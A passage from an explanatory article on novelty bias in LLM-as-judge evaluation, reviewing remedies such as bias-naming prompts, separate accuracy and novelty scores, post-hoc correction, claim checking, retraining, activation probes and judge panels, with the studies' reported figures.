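Naming the bias in the review sometimes improves accuracy. Claude's accuracy on the fake citations was 84.4% when the review named the bias and 80.8% when it mentioned only "any systematic bias". For some other biases, the general review worked just as well.

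Some of these gains could come from overcorrection. Every fake citation was in a wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The tests of confident phrasing and elaborate formatting had the same flaw.

Strong warnings can also make judges ignore real differences. In 91 of Zhao and colleagues' 100 pairs, two people had independently preferred the more complete answer. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 21.0%. Under the strictest instructions, which required ties in some cases, GPT-5.5 picked the more complete answer only 2% of the time. The judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones, so a test of accuracy alone would not have detected this problem.

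A warning about novelty could also make a judge rate an original proposal and a routine one equally. In Sternlicht and colleagues' tests of originality, a warning against trivial novelty helped with AI-written ideas but contributed to one judge being too strict.

### Scoring accuracy and novelty separately

A judge asked only which answer is "better" can let novelty make up for errors without anyone noticing. Asking the judge to rate accuracy first, in a separate prompt that doesn't mention novelty, makes this easier to see. Sinhahajari and colleagues used part of this approach by reporting separate scores for originality and non-obviousness, without adding them up.

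Separate scores for accuracy and novelty still need a rule for combining them. Suppose one claim scores 4 out of 10 for accuracy and 9 for novelty, and another scores 8 and 4. Adding the scores favours the first claim, by 13 to 12. If a claim must score at least 7 for accuracy before its novelty counts, the second ranks higher. This arithmetic supports setting such a minimum, as do experiments like Yang and Shi's, where adding novelty to quality rewarded false claims, but neither directly tests whether a minimum reduces novelty bias.

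A minimum probability can also create familiarity bias when the judge can't check the claims. In the earlier example, 45 of the 140 surprising claims that a source passed on were true, so each claim had about a 32% chance of being true. A judge that required at least 50% would reject all 140, including the 45 true ones. It would be better to reject only claims with evidence against them and send the uncertain ones for checking.

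Separate scores may still influence each other, since a judge could rate an answer as more accurate because it is unusual. Researchers can detect this by applying the crossed design to the accuracy scores alone.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Another inexpensive option is to estimate how much a judge rewards novelty and subtract that amount. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why ordinary comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. They studied length and elaboration, but the argument applies to any fixed feature of an answer. For novelty, the quality that a judge appears to see in an answer would be

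apparent quality = true quality + c × novelty

where c is the bias. If novel answers win often, c may be large or the novel answers may really be better. Raising the true quality of each answer by δ × its novelty, and lowering c by δ, predicts exactly the same verdicts. More comparisons don't help.

The usual correction assumes that quality and novelty are unrelated, so it removes any rise in apparent quality with novelty. Suppose the judge's bias, c, is 0.5 per unit of novelty, but quality falls by 0.3 per unit. Apparent quality then rises by only 0.2 per unit, so the correction removes 0.2 and leaves a bias of 0.3. If quality instead rises by 0.3 per unit, the correction removes 0.8 and creates a familiarity bias of 0.3.

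Xu and colleagues got mixed results from correcting for length. On one set of pairs designed to make worse answers look attractive, a correction fitted to human labels raised a judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On news summaries, where longer summaries tended to be better, correcting for length without human labels reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 52% to 43%.

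They describe two safeguards. One is to show the judge the same content with and without the feature, so that true quality cancels out and the difference in scores gives c. The other is to collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted verdicts, no harmful correction passed this second test in their trials, but even with 40, only 59% of the useful ones passed.

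### Checking the claims that decide the verdict

If a judge overrates unfamiliar claims because it can't check them, the most direct remedy is to give it a way to check. Checking one fact can be enough. For example, a judge can reject the theory that heat from the Earth's core causes the seasons if it finds that the heat reaching the surface from the Earth's interior is less than a thousandth of the heat from sunlight. For a program or a calculation, the judge can run a test instead of relying on a written source.

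Outdated references can introduce familiarity bias. If a reference answer was written before a discovery, a judge that follows it will mark as wrong any answer that reflects the discovery. Researchers who test a judge with references should therefore include some correct answers that contradict older sources.

Searching for earlier work can check whether an idea is new, though Sternlicht and colleagues found that giving judges related papers improved only some of them. *NoveltyScope* (2026) tells its judge to choose the score that best fits the retrieved evidence, rather than try to prove absolute novelty, and to avoid using the middle score as a default. A second model then accepts the score or asks the judge to reconsider it once, using the same evidence. It may catch a misreading, but it can't supply a paper that the search missed.

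### Retraining the judge

Lai and colleagues retrained two judges using the biases that BiasScope had found in them. They started with UltraFeedback, a collection of paired better and worse replies, and had a larger model rewrite the worse replies to include those biases. They then trained each judge on these pairs with direct preference optimization. The table shows the judges' error rates on RewardBench.

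| Training | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Unaltered pairs | 20.6% | 23.2% |
| Pairs with biased worse replies | 13.3% | 20.3% |

Training on the biased replies lowered the two judges' error rates by only 1.0 and 1.2 points compared with no training. The effect looks largest in comparison with training on unaltered pairs, because that training made both judges worse. Most of the improvement over no training was in reasoning, where Mistral's error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%, but its error rate on safety questions rose from 13.6% to 20.2%.

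The training mixed many biases, so its results provide little evidence about novelty bias. The researchers measured accuracy on a general benchmark instead of resistance to any particular bias. The rewritten replies were also always the worse ones, so a judge could have learned to penalize their style.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measured resistance to bias more directly with its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. The benchmark covers 12 biases: preferences based on length, authority, formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone, concrete detail, majority opinion, position, gender, race, and "superficial reflection", where a remark about pausing to think makes the second answer look like a correction of the first. It doesn't cover novelty bias, and it classifies the "familiar knowledge" mistakes described earlier as errors of understanding rather than bias.

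To retrain judges, the researchers had GPT-4o write plausible wrong answers with misleading features such as a confident tone. Qwen2.5-7B first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning about pairs of answers that included these, then received rewards for correct verdicts. Adding a misleading feature reversed 26.9% of its correct verdicts before training and 10.8% afterwards. The same training without the specially written answers reduced the figure to 20.7%, so part of the gain came from ordinary practice at judging.

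The retrained judge may have overcorrected. It correctly judged 77.4% of the pairs with misleading features but only 72.1% of the original pairs. A judge that ignored those features should do about equally well on both. It may have learned to count the features against an answer, which would help on this benchmark because the expected bias always favours the wrong answer. But the rewritten pairs may also have been easier, because the researchers discarded many for which a stronger judge no longer chose the right answer.

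When the researchers increased the specially written training pairs from one for every four ordinary pairs to one for every one, resistance to bias didn't improve. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 75.2% on RewardBench and from 60.7% to 53.2% on another general benchmark.

### Reading the judge's internal state

Schopf and colleagues' method, Think-Probe-Respond, estimates a research idea's novelty from a model's internal activations. The model first reasons about the idea using descriptions of five novelty levels, without giving a number. When it finishes reasoning, the researchers record the activations in its last layer. A simple classifier, trained on ideas scored by experts, uses these activations to predict the novelty level. The model then receives the description of that level and writes a justification for it.

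Across nine open models, the method's macro-F1 was on average 22.3% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative's. Its scores were still low, between 20.0 and 25.2 out of 100, where random marks would score about 18.5. Prompted judges rarely recognised ideas with no novelty. Most of the models became better at this with the method, but the three Qwen models still identified none correctly.

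When Schopf and colleagues read the model's activations at the first word of its reasoning, the average macro-F1 was already 20.0, compared with 22.3 at the end. The rest of the reasoning therefore contributed little, although they conclude that the model's judgment of novelty forms mainly during reasoning.

The method requires access to a model's activations, which most users of commercial models don't have. It also addresses mistakes about what is new, not how much weight a judge gives to novelty. To reduce that weight, researchers could train a similar classifier to predict which answer is correct, using pairs in which the novel answer is right about half the time.

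### Panels of judges

Using several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average score is about as reliable as the average score of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Because the correlation between judges was 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. On one dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for its best member.

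Newer models also share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Combining six leading models with five small open ones raised the equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the small models were less accurate, and on the same questions the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

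These studies measured errors of every kind. Voting doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. For example, averaging the votes of the five judges in the earlier table would still leave a shift of about 30 points towards explanations labelled new.

A panel of judges could cancel novelty bias if some of its members had familiarity bias. For example, if one judge has a novelty bias of 6 points and another has a familiarity bias of 3, giving the second judge twice as much weight brings the panel's weighted average bias to zero. Developers would have to measure each judge's bias on the kind of material it will assess, because a panel that is balanced on short stories may not be balanced on scientific claims.
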